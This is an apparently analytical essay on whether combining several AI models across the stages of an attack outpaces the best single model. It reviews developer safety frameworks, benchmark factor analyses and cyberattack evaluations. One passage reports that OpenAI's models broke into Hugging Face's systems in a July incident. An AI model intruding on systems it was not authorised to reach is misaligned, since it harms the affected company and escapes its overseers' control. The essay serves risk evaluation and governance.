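Anthropic and OpenAI both judge some abilities against a baseline of technology from a fixed date. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

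If each developer compared its new model with the latest competing one, every release could be slightly more dangerous than the last and none would look like a big change. A fixed comparison date avoids this problem, because a model that can do the dangerous thing crosses the threshold even if competitors already sell models that can do it.

But the same choice makes it easy to overlook combinations of models. An attacker with only the tools of 2021 and Model C doesn't have A or B, and completes the chain only 16% of the time. The evaluator could instead give the attacker all of today's models and compare the result with 2021, since the wording doesn't clearly rule this out. But the 57.6% success rate would then come from using all three models, and the evaluator would still have to decide how much of the increase was due to C.

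When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough, its internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models that have already crossed the capability thresholds, and any public evidence about those models' safeguards. In the example, neither A nor B has crossed a threshold, since they complete the chain only 18% and 16% of the time. If C were an OpenAI model, the group's review would therefore leave out A and B, the two models that make C's release important.

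The EU code includes a broader range of evidence. It lists market analyses, including analyses of what other available models can do, as one way for a provider to gather background information about a risk. These analyses could lead a careful provider to notice A and B, but gathering information about other models is much less than testing the new model alongside them.

### The release that completes a composite

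The main objection to testing models one at a time is Model C, which scores lower than A when tested alone but takes the composite past the threshold when A and B are already available. Defenders of the single-model view can reply that developers should analyse each release's marginal risk. That is a good reply if the analysis asks the right question. Assume that the attacker would never succeed without AI, and compare C's release with three different starting points:

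| Comparison | Starting point | With C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C instead of no AI | 0% | 16% | +16 points |
| C instead of the best single model, A | 18% | 16% | −2 points |
| C added to A and B | 36% | 57.6% | +21.6 points |

The last two comparisons could both be called marginal-risk analysis, but they lead to opposite conclusions. In the middle one, C is a substitute for A and therefore adds nothing. In the last, C is added to everything the attacker already has. The last comparison is the relevant one for public safety, because releasing C doesn't take A away from anyone.

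The frameworks mostly use marginal risk as a possible reason to proceed. Anthropic defines it as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The company has to publish an extra analysis only if it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and relies partly on this argument to continue. It must then describe how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

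These are sensible checks on a company that wants to say "others are doing it anyway". They also require the company to admit when its model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the industry's total. But in the example nobody would start the analysis, because C looks safe alone and its developer has no need to excuse it by pointing to other models.

OpenAI has a similar provision. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Judging the overall risk thoroughly might well uncover a dangerous combination, but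 OpenAI has to do this only when it wants to relax its safeguards.

NIST's approach is more favourable to the reply. The second draft of its guidance, from January 2025, puts much more weight on marginal risk and encourages developers to compare what malicious actors could do with a model to what they could already do with other models and tools. A developer could follow that advice by adding C to A and B, or by comparing C only with A. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require either.

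Some existing language would cover C if developers took it literally. For the less novel kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. If C raised their chance of success from 36% to 57.6%, its developer couldn't honestly make that argument. OpenAI's cyber threshold also refers to "existing bottlenecks". If A and B have already made the first two subtasks easy, the third is the remaining bottleneck, and C removes much of it.

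Neither text tells a developer to check for this by testing its model with a competitor's. Timing is also a problem. Between its regular reports, Anthropic analyses a new model separately if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. A model like C might be no better overall than its predecessors and differ only in what it is good at. Anthropic would then not analyse its risks until the next regular report, which could be months away.

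The rules may change, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun, but the published framework still dates from April 2025. OpenAI decided to revise it because of Astra's cyber abilities and a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and the isolation of its research systems. In its November post, OpenAI added that it now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from there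 to public release. OpenAI could ask about competitors' models in those reviews, but it described the task as checking whether the protections suit the model's own capabilities and access.

A suitable requirement could be simple. An evaluator could run the chain with the best combination of models already available, then run it again with the new model allowed at every stage. The difference between the results would be the new model's marginal contribution. A government institute is better placed to do this than a developer, because several companies can give it versions of their models that don't refuse. The two runs would also show whether the models can work together at all, which is an assumption behind the calculated 57.6%.

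The developer of C would still be judged on its own release, so the single-model view would still work for deciding who has to act, but not for forecasting, because the second run measures the composite. Anyone who relies on marginal-risk analysis to flag C needs estimates of what the available models can do together before and after C's release.

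## The case that one general ability makes the two forecasts nearly equal

On the third view, a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most other things. The best single model therefore stays close to the composite, and a forecaster can use the date predicted for either.

In the extreme case, each model has a single ability level and each subtask requires a certain level. The first model to master the hardest subtask can also do all the others, so the composite lead is zero, however many developers there are. Nobody thinks real models are quite this simple, so the disagreement is about how closely they fit this description.

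### One component behind many benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

Researchers look for a similar factor in AI models with principal component analysis. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variance (the usual measure of how much scores differ between models). This sum is the first component. The second component captures as much as it can of what is left, on condition that it has no correlation with the first, and so on. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at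 r, and each has the same variance, then

first component's share of the variance = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With twelve unrelated benchmarks the share is 8%. If all twelve correlate at 0.79, it is 81%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variance. All its main weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). A model that scores high on this component therefore does well on nearly all the benchmarks, so Epoch AI calls the component general capability.

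The other half of the variance isn't all specialisation, because most of the remaining components were no larger than those Epoch AI got from random data of the same shape. The exact share is also uncertain, because many models had no score on many benchmarks. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the nearest neighbours in the data, which may make models look more alike than they are.

The second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, on which a model works through long tasks with a computer, and negative weights to two visual benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component therefore captured a pattern of strengths that distinguished one developer's models from another's,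 but this pattern was much weaker than the general one.

### An index with one number per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the dominance of the first component. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then choose the values that best fit the known scores:

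expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. These curves can place two models on one scale even if they were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

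The formula also rules out a composite lead by assumption. With positive slopes, a higher C means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the same model ranks first on all of them. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, make the same point about their own similar curves and offer an optional correction for particular tasks. A forecaster who fills in missing subtask scores from a one-number index will therefore find no composite lead, even if one exists. The index supports the third view only to the extent that actual scores match its predictions.

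On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues matched the actual scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average. But the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things, and write that a single number can't fully describe a model.

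They also estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. This gives the third view its strongest argument about dates. If one developer leads another by 0.1 units on the last subtask, the second catches up in about two months at that rate, so even real specialisation gives only a short composite lead. In late 2025 the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other overall, or roughly four months of progress.

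### How closely benchmarks agree

A separate analysis by Epoch AI compares benchmarks in pairs using Spearman rank correlations, which depend only on the order in which two benchmarks place the models they share. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Across 17 benchmarks (the method notes give 15), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A forecaster who knows that a model is good at mathematics can therefore predict its coding results nearly as well as its results on another mathematics test.

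Even with a correlation of 0.68, two benchmarks will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time, if scores follow a roughly normal distribution. Some of those differences come from random error in the scores, so the true correlation is higher than the measured one.

Other researchers have found much the same with different data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Lin and Lin ranked models in a single order and checked it against held-out benchmark families. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.84.

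The most careful recent analysis is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which fixed its hypotheses and pass marks in advance. Zhu used scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. One organisation runs every test on that leaderboard in the same way, which reduces noise from differences in set-up. Ninety-six model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component explained 79% of the variance. A standard test for the number of factors retained only one.

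Even a strong general factor doesn't ensure that the best overall model leads on every benchmark. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined 4,576 mostly small, open models on six benchmarks. The first component explained 76% of the variance, but the model with the best average ranked 441st in mathematics. That rank is still in the top tenth, so it counts as good agreement in a correlation, but the composite uses only the top model on each subtask.

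### Models released years apart

Most of these correlations are calculated across models from several years. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI's short version of the analysis adds that wide time ranges help explain high correlations on benchmarks where current models differ, including METR's and FrontierMath. Someone misusing AI chooses among the models available now, so how old models rank against new ones doesn't matter to that choice.

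An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Three developers each release one model a year. Each cell gives the model's score on subtask 1, then on subtask 2:

| Year | Developer X | Developer Y | Developer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20, 10 | 15, 15 | 10, 20 |
| 2024 | 40, 30 | 35, 35 | 30, 40 |
| 2025 | 60, 50 | 55, 55 | 50, 60 |
| 2026 | 80, 70 | 75, 75 | 70, 80 |

Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the subtasks is 0.89, and the first component captures 97% of the variance. But within any one year, the correlation is −1. X always leads on the first subtask and Z on the second.

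If the hazard threshold is 80 on both subtasks, the composite reaches it in 2026 and no single model does. But the composite leads by only three months, because Y needs five more points on each subtask and gains 20 points a year. If progress slowed to five points a year after 2026, the lead would be a year, even though the table would be the same. We can't tell from the correlation which model leads today or how long the composite's lead will last.

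In real data too, a positive correlation across a broad population of models can turn negative in a narrower one. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of +0.50 between a mathematics benchmark and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a chosen subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, since large models beat small ones on both tests. The subset wasn't a sample of frontier models, so the result doesn't show how today's best models compare.

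### Taking out the release date

Newer models in the frontier data tend to be more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models. Researchers can correct for this by predicting each model's score from its release date, subtracting that prediction from the actual score and repeating the analysis on the differences.

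Krakauer made this correction with 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. Zhu instead measured the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error on that change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A single factor remained after the correction in both studies, which is good evidence that the general factor reflects more than newer models beating older ones.

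It is weaker evidence about the composite, because the correction leaves in many models that a composite would never use. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their flagships, and a small model is usually worse at everything than a large one from the same month, which alone keeps correlations high. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues from older leaderboard data that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a proxy for model size. The relevant comparison is between the strongest models of different developers at the same time.

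Analyses of that kind are rare and small. Krakauer divided the models into periods short enough for release dates to make little difference. The first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. For later models, Krakauer had to drop one benchmark and had only four models left. The first component explained 64% of the variance and the average correlation was 0.43, but four models are too few for any test of significance. The trend is consistent with developers first using the same methods and then specialising, but it could also be an accident of which models had complete scores.

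Krakauer's further argument for specialisation is less convincing. After removing the first component, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 among the five benchmarks and takes this as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But removing a component that weights five benchmarks equally forces the average to about −0.25 even if the rest is pure noise, because each model's remaining scores must sum to zero. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still correlated at +0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science were correlated at −0.80.

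*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a newer comparison, tests how ten recent models affect the people who use them. The median rank correlation was 0.73 on its positive measures, yet GLM-5.2, ninth overall on those measures, came first on support for creativity. This is a clear case of a weak model leading on one measure, though supporting a user's creativity has little in common with a stage of an attack.

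### What the correlations imply for the lead

The earlier formula for the composite's advantage converts these correlations into rough lead times. The table below assumes five models, nine subtasks and the same 0.2 spread in log scores as before. It also assumes that subtasks correlate as strongly as the benchmarks did, and that the best single model's chance of completing the chain doubles every six months.

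| Average correlation | Where the figure comes from | Composite's advantage | Composite lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | Zhu, all release dates | 1.2 times | 2 months |
| 0.71 | Krakauer, date trend removed | 1.3 times | 2.5 months |
| 0.43 | Krakauer, four latest models | 1.9 times | 5 months |
| 0 | No general factor | 4.0 times | 12 months |

Removing the date trend barely changes the result. Even with the lowest measured correlation, which is also the least reliable, the lead is less than half as long as it would be with no general factor. On these assumptions the third view is roughly right, and a forecaster who tracked only single models would usually be late by months rather than years.

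Doubling the spread to 0.4 would double every lead in the table. But a low correlation doesn't guarantee a long lead. If the leading developers' models are almost equal in general ability, small differences or measurement error can scramble their order. The correlation among them would then be close to zero, but the composite would hardly beat any of them.

### Several abilities, or one

Some researchers describe models with several abilities instead of one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and finds systematic differences between models that overall scores hide. According to Zhu, that analysis found eight factors using a fairly permissive rule for counting them. Zhu used a stricter rule and kept one factor, but also tried three. After correction for release date, the three corresponded roughly to agentic work, academic knowledge and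 hard physics problems. They were strongly related, with two of the three correlations between them at 0.67 and 0.72.

Zhu then tested whether the extra factors improved predictions. An average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance on four benchmarks of paid work and practical computer tasks, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the prediction methods that fitted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. One number therefore gives a forecaster most of the available information about a typical model on a typical benchmark. The remaining few per cent could still matter for the composite, because it selects the exceptions.

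The choice of benchmarks also affects how many factors appear. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight in their index. Sha and Zhao found that two of the six benchmarks on their leaderboard correlated at 0.96, so they were nearly the same test. A collection full of near-duplicates will show a strong general factor, and if no benchmark tests some stage of an attack, the results can't show that models differ at that stage.

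### Deep and contingent accounts

Scores alone also can't explain why a general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, and benchmark results would look much the same under either. In the "deep" account, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" account, there are many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work.

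If the deep account is right, the composite lead is close to zero and will stay there whatever developers choose to work on. A model would acquire attack skills even if its developer never trained it on them. If the contingent account is right, the lead depends on business decisions. It stays short while developers pursue the same customers with similar training data, and grows if one concentrates on software and another on science. It could also differ between subtasks. Models would probably improve together at finding software flaws, because that is close to work every developer sells. Developers have less reason to keep pace with each other on a subtask that few paying customers need.

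Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent account. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence and gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which would make less sense if one ability drove everything. Even that spending isn't decisive, because specialised data might improve models broadly. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores still follow general capability on an unusual task that can't have been in the training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

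Zhu's data from July 2026 show that the general factor was still strong several months after Epoch AI's analysis, despite the spending on specialised data. We would expect this if the deep account were true, but also if the pattern were contingent and rich developers simply kept improving everything at once. A forecaster who relies on the third view should therefore treat a short composite lead as a fact about the current market, and check it again whenever developers' priorities change.

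## Whether different models lead on different subtasks of a threat chain

Models that score well on one general benchmark usually score well on the others. But those benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding and academic knowledge, while the composite depends on which model leads at each stage of an attack. There is much less evidence about who leads at each stage, and nearly all of it concerns cyberattacks.

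### Finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, scored the same AI agents on three tasks involving the same software flaws. An agent here is a model together with the software that lets it run commands. The researchers rebuilt 25 real open-source systems with 40 known flaws, for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. They set three tasks for each flaw:

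- Detect: the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and has to find a flaw and write a working exploit for it.
- Exploit: the agent gets a description of one particular flaw and has to write an exploit.
- Patch: the agent gets the description and has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. Three ran in their developers' own coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The other five ran in a simple program the researchers built, marked "custom" below. The last column is the product of the Detect and Exploit scores. It leaves out Patch because an attacker doesn't need to fix anything.

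| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Detect × Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | 2.9% |
| Codex CLI (o3) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 5.9% |
| Codex CLI (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | 1.6% |
| Custom (o3) | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Custom (GPT-4.1) | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Custom (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 1.0% |
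| Custom (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 3.4% |
| Custom (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| Composite | 12.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 8.4% |

OpenAI's o3 in Codex CLI led on Detect, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the custom program led on Exploit, and the two Codex agents tied for first on Patch. Multiplying the best success rates on each subtask gives a composite score 1.4 times that of the best single agent. If success rates double every six months, as in the earlier examples, that is a lead of about three months.

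The product isn't a real success rate, though. Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks separately, and the Exploit task gives every agent a description of the flaw, even if the agent couldn't have found it alone. Detect already requires a working exploit, so multiplying the two scores counts exploitation twice. Codex CLI with o3 found and exploited a flaw on 12.5% of the Detect tasks, more than the 8.4% calculated for the composite. Passing its work to Claude could have helped only where it found a flaw but failed to exploit it, and the Detect score doesn't record those cases.

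The counts are also small. The top Detect score represents five of 40 flaws and the second-highest represents two, a difference that could easily be chance. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, criticises BountyBench for having only 40 flaws, a limit it attributes to preparing each one by hand. Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the table doesn't show which models lead today.

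BountyBench can still show how much the answer depends on the software around the model. Among the five custom agents, which all ran in the same program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on all three tasks, so a composite of those five would be no better than Claude alone. The split between developers appears only when OpenAI's own product is included. It remains when each model uses whichever software suits it best, with o3 scoring 12.5% on Detect and 47.5% on Exploit, against 5% and 67.5% for Claude. BountyBench is therefore stronger evidence that different agents lead at different stages than that different models do.

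Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents increasingly detailed hints about where the flaw was. Many agents tied when they had little or no information, and the differences between them grew as they were given more. When nearly every model fails a stage, the results can't show which one is best at it. The same problem arises when scores are high, as on Patch, where the three commercial products were within one flaw of each other.

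### Who has led since

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the 32-step simulated attack, has since compared several much stronger models under one procedure. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tests narrower skills with shorter tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six that would take a human expert more than eight hours, while GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. Mythos Preview was ahead on every test where the two models' results differed, so a forecaster who combined the best results from both would have ended up with the same results as from Mythos Preview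 alone.

Two months later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On 70 of the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as the older Opus 4.5. Both did worse relative to the closed models on the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months older.

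Unlike the closed models, these open models are therefore better at separate tasks than at long attacks, but they lead on neither. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4-Pro on both. It came closest to leading at the start of the attack, where it reached step 7 using marginally fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI treats the results on long attacks as weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations.

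The top place on the 32-step attack had changed hands by then. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic led in May and OpenAI in July, but each time one company's model was ahead on the whole attack. A composite has no advantage when one model is best at everything, even if the leading model changes over time.

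OpenAI then moved further ahead of its own earlier work. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for separate skills as well as complete operations:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
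| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage operations (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, challenges solved (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on every skill, though only barely on evasion, so the composite of the two models is the same as Astra alone. If the three separate skills formed a chain, Astra would complete it 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 41%, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from evasion. Because Astra has perfect scores on the other two skills, a competitor's model could raise this composite only by being better at evasion. Irregular's comparison doesn't include any competitor's model.

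The gap between the two models was much larger on complete operations than their scores on separate skills would suggest. Astra succeeded 2.2 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, but multiplying the separate scores gives a ratio of only 1.3. The tasks differ, so the two ratios needn't match. Still, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a similar pattern in April, with continued improvement on short puzzles but significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Newer models seem to gain a lot from staying focused through long tasks, which helps at every stage and so strengthens the best single model as well as the composite.

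The latest result, from 1 December, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a better-protected simulated network in which the designers had deliberately left no route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test was easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services from the start. There were also no human defenders. Even so, the three models can be compared with each other because they faced the same conditions. All three were OpenAI's, so the result can't show whether any competitor is better at part of the attack.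 AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.

### Counting the patterns

Four of these studies score multiple models on multiple kinds of attack task. The table lists BountyBench's full results separately from those for the five agents that ran in the same program.

| Study | What it compares | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all agents | 8 agents on 3 tasks | Leads split between agents |
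| Zhang and colleagues, same program | 5 models on 3 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout |
| AISI, May 2026 | 2 closed models on long tasks and 2 simulations | Mythos Preview throughout |
| AISI, July 2026 | 2 open models on short tasks and long attacks | GLM-5.2 throughout |
| Irregular | 2 OpenAI models on separate skills and whole operations | GPT-6 Astra throughout |

Different models lead on different subtasks in one of the four studies, the oldest, and that split disappears when all the models run in the same software. In the other three, one model leads on every subtask, so a composite of the models compared does no better than that model alone. Irregular's result deserves less weight than the others because a developer's new model usually beats its old one at most things.

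Some evidence points the other way, but it doesn't include scores. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that its engineers used several leading models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of their own cloud platform. They found that "different models had different strengths" and might suit different ways of working. The engineers had used the models themselves on a real system, so their judgement deserves some weight. But every model found problems worth fixing, and without scores we can't tell whether the differences were large enough to affect a forecast.

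Simulated attacks also tend to hide strengths that a composite would use. The steps in the 32-step attack come in sequence, so a model that stalls at step 11 usually never attempts step 20, and the results wouldn't show it even if it were the best model at that step. To compare models at each stage, an evaluator would have to start them all from the same prepared position. BountyBench does something like this when it gives every agent a description of the flaw. Three results in which one model leads throughout therefore don't prove that no weaker model leads on any subtask.

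Developers' own results don't fill the gap. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collects the best reported scores on four cybersecurity benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol is first or joint first on all of them:

- 83.6 on CyberGym
- about 70 on ExploitBench, level with Claude Opus 5
- 25 and 35 on the two-hour and six-hour versions of ExploitGym
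- 93 on CVE-Bench

Here too, one model appears to lead throughout, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were the only models surveyed with any reported cybersecurity scores. The best reported score may not be the highest any model could get. Developers also choose their own test conditions, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes cases in which models did worse in independent tests than their developers reported.

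General leaderboards can mislead in the opposite direction, by making it seem likely that each developer leads on something. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the top model would beat the fourth in only about 53% of votes. But a near-tie in how much people like the answers is weak evidence of how models rank on attack tasks, and in April a single model, Mythos Preview, was the first to finish the 32-step attack.

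The cyber results also don't carry over to chemical or biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its comparison of open and closed models. A biological project includes stages that have nothing to do with computers, and models that improve together at software won't necessarily improve together at those stages.

### Where different strengths come from

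Training data is the most obvious source of differences between models. A model that has seen many examples of one kind of work tends to do it better, and developers buy different data. Reinforcement learning then adds to the differences by having a model attempt many tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour earns a good score. Stanford HAI describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model by comparing groups of answers against predefined rules, so people didn't need to label answers as good or bad.

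Such training works best when a rule can distinguish success from failure. Fixing a software flaw suits it because developers can run the repaired program and see whether its tests still pass. Rules are harder to write for work whose success depends on how people react. Two developers' models may therefore both become very good at easily scored subtasks and differ more on the rest. This plausibly explains why some skills advance sooner than others, but outsiders know too little about the companies' training to check.

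Commercial priorities determine much of what developers train for. Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents probably explains part of the "Claudiness" pattern that Epoch AI found across general benchmarks. Software companies pay for models that write and repair code. In BountyBench, the three commercial coding agents all scored at least 87.5% on Patch, while no custom agent scored above 60%. Stanford HAI expects competition to shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields as leading models become harder to tell apart. If so, the models' strengths could differ more than they do now.

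Models also differ in how well they handle images and tools. An attack stage that involves reading a screen needs different abilities from one carried out in a text terminal. Even the best models have uneven skill with images. On ClockBench, which asks for the time on analogue clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. BountyBench covers agents that work in a terminal, and Zhang and colleagues left browser use for later work, so their results would not show any differences between models that depend on seeing a web page.

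The surrounding software is the best documented of these causes, because researchers can hold the model fixed and change everything else. Moving o3 from the custom program to Codex CLI raised its Patch score from 35% to 90%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.5 points higher on Patch in Claude Code than in the custom program, but 10 points lower on Exploit. This comparison is imperfect because the custom version also used Claude's extended thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial products' file-editing tools help with repairs but may needlessly complicate writing an exploit.

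*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports an even larger effect on finding flaws. Ordinary security tools raised the number of flaws a model found only slightly, from 1 to 4 in one application and from 3 to 6 in another. Software that led the model through a professional tester's method found about four times as many flaws as the tools alone. The choice of model still mattered. With the same software, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 of 118 flaws, and in longer runs it stopped following the method and began testing at random.

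On a harder task, the software a model ran in made almost no difference. *ExploitBench* (2026) tested nine models on 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and graded how far each model got towards full control. Running GPT-5.5 in its developer's command-line program added one success at one level. Replacing the public models with Mythos Preview, in the same basic set-up, added 18. Those successes covered several types of bug, so Mythos Preview wasn't just better at one kind of exploitation.

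These results are compatible if software mainly helps a model use abilities it already has. Public models in 2025 could repair most flaws when given convenient tools, but no convenient tool let the public models of early 2026 take over V8. A lead from software is likely to be short, because someone can often build similar software for another model, while a lead from training lasts until a competitor trains a matching model.

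### What a model can do and what users can get from it

A model's underlying capability is what it can do without restrictions. Its accessible capability is what a particular user can get from it, given its safeguards and limits on who may use it. Each comparison so far concerns one or the other, and the same models can rank differently on the two.

AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, and states that the results don't apply to the public versions. That is the right test of underlying capability, but the public can't get the same performance. In *ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had restricted access, was far ahead of every public model. A forecaster who included it would have concluded that the best AI could reliably take over V8, but the best model available to ordinary users was still well short of that.

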